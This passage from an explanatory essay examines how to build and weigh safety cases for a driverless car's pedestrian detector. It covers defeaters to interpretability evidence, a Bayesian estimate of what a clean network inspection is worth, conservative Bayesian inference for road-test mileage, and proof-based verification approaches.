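- Sub-claim A: it met this limit in testing. Evidence: 37,000 encounters without a dangerous miss.
- Sub-claim B: the engineers know which properties of people and scenes affect the detector. Evidence: tests that vary one property at a time, plus the features found in the network and the effects of ablating them.
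- Sub-claim C: the test encounters had those properties about as often as encounters in customers' cars will. Evidence: a comparison of the test images with recordings from the roads where customers drive.
- Sub-claim D: the detector in the car is the one that the engineers tested. Evidence: release records and tests on the car's own hardware.

The internal finding directly supports only sub-claim B, but it can still affect the top claim because each property listed in B is something to check in C. Suppose the analysis shows that the contrast between clothing and asphalt matters. The engineers check the 37,000 encounters and find that only 300 involved a person in a pale coat on a pale road. With no misses in those 300, the 3/n bound for such people is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit in the top claim. The engineers now know to collect more encounters of this kind.

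A favourable finding, that the detector relies only on legs and heads, is open to several defeaters.

| Defeater | What could answer it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is incomplete, and the detector uses a cue that none of its features captures | Run the detector on the dictionary's reconstructions and count the people it misses; examine the patches with the largest errors | Cues that never occur in the recorded images |
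| The "leg" feature stays off for some people | Check it on labelled images of children, wheelchair users and people in long coats | Groups that nobody labelled |
| Removing any direction would have made the boxes disappear | Remove random directions at the same strength | Cues spread over several features |
| The developer has retrained the network | Repeat the analysis and the tests on the new release | Changes too small for the analysis to detect |
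| The analysts found what they expected to find | Have them examine networks with and without planted shortcuts, without knowing which is which | Shortcuts unlike the planted ones |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current safety case practice and proposes a method in which developers look for ways the system may not be safe. For sub-claim B, this means searching for features that shouldn't matter, such as clothing or background, and reporting how thorough the search was. Sensible features are easy to find, and finding them doesn't show that irrelevant ones are absent.

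If the defeaters are not answered, sub-claim B must rely on the tests that vary one property at a time. A careful developer would therefore not let the whole argument depend on the dictionary. Even if every defeater is answered, the top claim covers only the detector. To judge whether the car's risk is acceptable, the developer also needs to know how often people are in the car's way, what the planner does after a miss and how well the brakes work. AMLAS assumes that engineers have already done this vehicle-level work.

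### What a clean inspection is worth

The fragment shows where internal evidence belongs but not how much weight it should carry. Engineers have proposed many methods for measuring confidence in a safety case, but little is known about how practitioners use them, so Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed some. Bayes' rule shows most clearly what the weight depends on. The numbers in the Bayesian example are all illustrative.

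Suppose there is a 20% chance that a detector relies on a shortcut. If it does, it fails dangerously in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and otherwise in 1 in 10 million. Engineers who inspect the network find the shortcut 80% of the time if there is one, and report one 10% of the time if there is none.

Among 1,000 such detectors, about 200 would have the shortcut. The inspection would catch 160 of these and pass 40. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the 800 detectors without the shortcut and pass the other 720. Of the 760 detectors that pass, 40 would have the shortcut, so a clean result lowers the chance of a shortcut from 20% to about 5%. An alarm would raise it to 67%, because 160 of the 240 flagged detectors would have the shortcut.

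Failure-free encounters also count against the shortcut. Each one is slightly more likely without it, and after n of them, the odds against a shortcut have grown by a factor of about

e^(n × (1/10,000 − 1/10,000,000))

The clean inspection multiplied those odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The two factors are equal when

n = ln(4.5) / 0.0000999 ≈ 15,000

So a clean inspection provides about as much evidence as 15,000 encounters without a failure. If a car meets someone in its way once per 1,000 km, collecting that many encounters on ordinary roads would take 15 million km of driving. If a few engineers could complete the inspection in a month, it would take far less effort than the driving.

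The inspection would lower the expected failure rate from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 187,000, and 98% of the remaining rate would come from the possibility that the inspection missed a shortcut. Reducing the chance of a shortcut to 0.1% would take about 55,000 failure-free encounters without the inspection and 40,000 with it, so most of the testing would still be needed.

Repeated inspections may not keep adding evidence the way independent encounters do. A second team with the same tools would probably overlook many of the same shortcuts, and if it overlooked exactly the same ones, its clean result would add no evidence. A dangerous miss is 1,000 times more likely with the shortcut than without it, so one miss soon after the inspection would raise the probability of the shortcut from 5% to 98%.

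The example also assumes that a detector without the shortcut fails once in 10 million encounters. Looking for the shortcut provides no evidence for that rate, and demonstrating it by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a failure.

### Has anyone measured the 80%?

The detection rate largely determines the result. This table keeps everything else in the example the same.

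| Shortcuts detected | Chance of a shortcut after a clean result | Equivalent failure-free encounters | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 16% | 2,500 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 50% | 12% | 5,900 | 1 in 81,000 |
| 80% | 5.3% | 15,000 | 1 in 187,000 |
| 95% | 1.4% | 29,000 | 1 in 680,000 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 45,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

At a 10% detection rate, the inspection flags detectors with and without shortcuts equally often, so its result provides no evidence about whether a detector has one. The false-alarm rate matters much less. Tripling it to 30% would raise the 5.3% only to 6.7%, although engineers would also investigate many more shortcuts that don't exist.

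Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for shortcuts in a pedestrian detector. In the planted-trojan experiment by Casper and colleagues, no single method helped people identify the trojans more than half the time. An assessor who used that figure as the detection rate would estimate at least a 12% chance that the detector has a shortcut after a clean inspection.

Measuring the rate would take fairly few detectors. Researchers could train some with shortcuts and some without, then give them to an inspection team that doesn't know which are which. If the team found the shortcut in all of 14 flawed detectors, the researchers could claim a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, because a team with a lower rate would find all 14 less than 5% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). If the team missed one, the researchers would need 22 flawed detectors to make the same claim. To show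 with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 10%, the team would have to inspect 29 sound detectors without raising an alarm.

A detection rate measured in a small experiment can easily mislead. If a team finds eight of ten planted shortcuts, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is only 49%. Even a well-measured rate applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so the experiment should include weak and diffuse cues, such as a slight preference for dark clothing, which are probably closer to what real training data would produce.

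### Letting prior evidence reduce the miles

Road testing raises the same question of how much earlier evidence should count. The RAND calculation, which requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, leaves out everything engineers knew about the car beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. With few or no failures in the data, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the result.

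Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require the assessor to invent a full prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a driverless car has met its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driverless cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

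Let ε be the death rate that the engineers aimed for, θ the prior confidence that they achieved it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If nobody has died in the test, the most pessimistic prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is good enough is then

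θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundred times lower and c is 95%. With a prior confidence of 90%, the car needs only 69 million miles without a death. With 10%, it needs 476 million, far more than RAND's calculation requires. RAND's 95% confidence instead means that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving RAND's required distance without a death.

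Strong prior confidence, if an assessor can justify it, therefore reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, like the guards that can overrule a network. The initial figure would be the share of similar past systems with similar evidence that later proved free of faults. Sparse-autoencoder analyses have no such record, because developers have not yet put a series of analysed detectors on the road and counted how many were free of faults.

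With the illustrative rates, a clean inspection result would multiply the odds θ/(1 − θ) by 4.5. By the formula, this would reduce the required test distance by ln(4.5) / (p − ε), or about 139 million miles. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs only 69 million miles without the inspection. A clean result would raise that confidence to almost 98%, and the car would need no road test.

That conclusion is wrong because it treats every way of missing the goal as a shortcut that the inspection could detect. Suppose half of the 10% doubt concerns the planner, the brakes and everything else outside the detector. A clean inspection then raises the confidence from 90% to only 93.6%, and the car still needs about 24 million miles. Before applying an inspection result to a claim about the whole car, a developer has to work out how much of the doubt concerns the network's features.

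Developers may also dislike that, under this method, no amount of test driving can support a claim better than the engineering goal, because the prior contains no evidence for one. A death also counts very heavily. After one death, showing a rate below 4.12 per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a common prior that treats all rates as equally likely. This is because the 90% confidence that the car meets its goal allows for the car being far better than the goal, in which case a death would be almost impossible. A death is therefore strong evidence that the car misses its goal.

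Software updates are a particular problem. Suppose a company replaces a version that has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first version drove, because the first version had strong evidence that it met its goal and the new one has only a comparison with its predecessor.

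A developer might want to support that comparison by showing that both versions use the same features. Dictionaries vary from run to run even for an unchanged network, so it would be hard to get from 80% to 99% that way.

### Conservative assumptions that aren't

A pessimistic assumption in one part of an assessment can produce an optimistic result in another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

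In the inspection example, too, the cautious assumption about the detection rate depends on the result. After a clean result, a careful assessor should assume a low rate, since that makes an overlooked shortcut more likely. After an alarm, a low rate is the optimistic assumption, because the alarm means a 67% chance of a shortcut if the detection rate is 80%, but only 56% if it is 50%. A developer who assumed the lower rate for every inspection to be safe would underestimate the danger in the detectors that the inspection had flagged.

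Correlation between tests can also change how well a clean record supports a safety claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models tests in which one run can affect the next, and finds that more successful runs can make an assessor more doubtful if the evidence from before the test is weak. Under the most pessimistic prior, the successes are consistent with a system that isn't quite good enough. The paper recommends collecting enough evidence before the test begins, which is a reasonable argument for examining a detector before putting it on the road.

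How engineers record failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who assumes the worst about the missing details can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Those details are also hard to get, because when a monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, usually in a simulation.

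### Proof instead of probability

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on detection rates by turning an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof about its performance, because a valid proof holds regardless of how often analysts are wrong.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), training 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs. The simplest way to prove accuracy is to run the network on all of them, which requires no understanding of how it works but quickly becomes impossible for larger networks.

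An explanation of how a network works can shorten a proof about its behaviour. Some networks that find the largest of four numbers do so by attending most to that number and copying it to the output. A proof can establish from the weights how strongly the attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works. It can then cover many inputs at once by considering numbers in pairs or triples instead of every combination of four. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

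Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. Unlike a saliency map or a list of features, a compact proof also tests the explanation, because an analyst who misunderstands the network will get a weak guarantee or none.

The main obstacle is the small, apparently patternless part of the weights that an explanation doesn't cover. Suppose this part makes 100 contributions to an output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the size of their sum is typically about 0.1. A short proof has no room to check every sign, so its bound must allow for a sum as large as 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances multiply until the bound no longer guarantees anything.

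Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal et al., 2024) deals with a nonlinear layer in networks that add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with only 14,400 inputs. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Checking every input is impossible for SMIRK's detector, which also has millions of parameters to explain.

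Unlike mechanistic interpretability, formal verification of perception networks doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. It usually proves a property of all images close to one given image. For example, a made-up detector might compute the score 2a − b from two pixels, a and b, and report a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65, so the detector reports a pedestrian for every image in that range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, the score can fall to 0.35, so the detection is no longer guaranteed.

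In a real network, the verifier has to carry such ranges through every layer, and they tend to grow too wide. If a is between 0.55 and 0.65 and a later layer computes a − a, the answer is always 0, but a simple verifier that treats the two copies as unrelated allows anything from −0.1 to 0.1. More careful methods track these relations but take much more computing. According to Paterson and colleagues, the techniques don't yet scale to the networks that many companies use.

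Verifiers can handle more meaningful image changes than arbitrary pixel noise. DeepCert, for example, can prove that a classifier's answers stay correct up to a certain level of fog. But the proof covers only the images in the verification set. If nobody in that set wears a pale coat, the proof doesn't cover people in pale coats, with or without fog.

AMLAS also asks developers to justify two assumptions behind any such proof: that the property they proved represents the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model represents the network and its surroundings well enough. The property is easy to write down for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of an image that contains a pedestrian.
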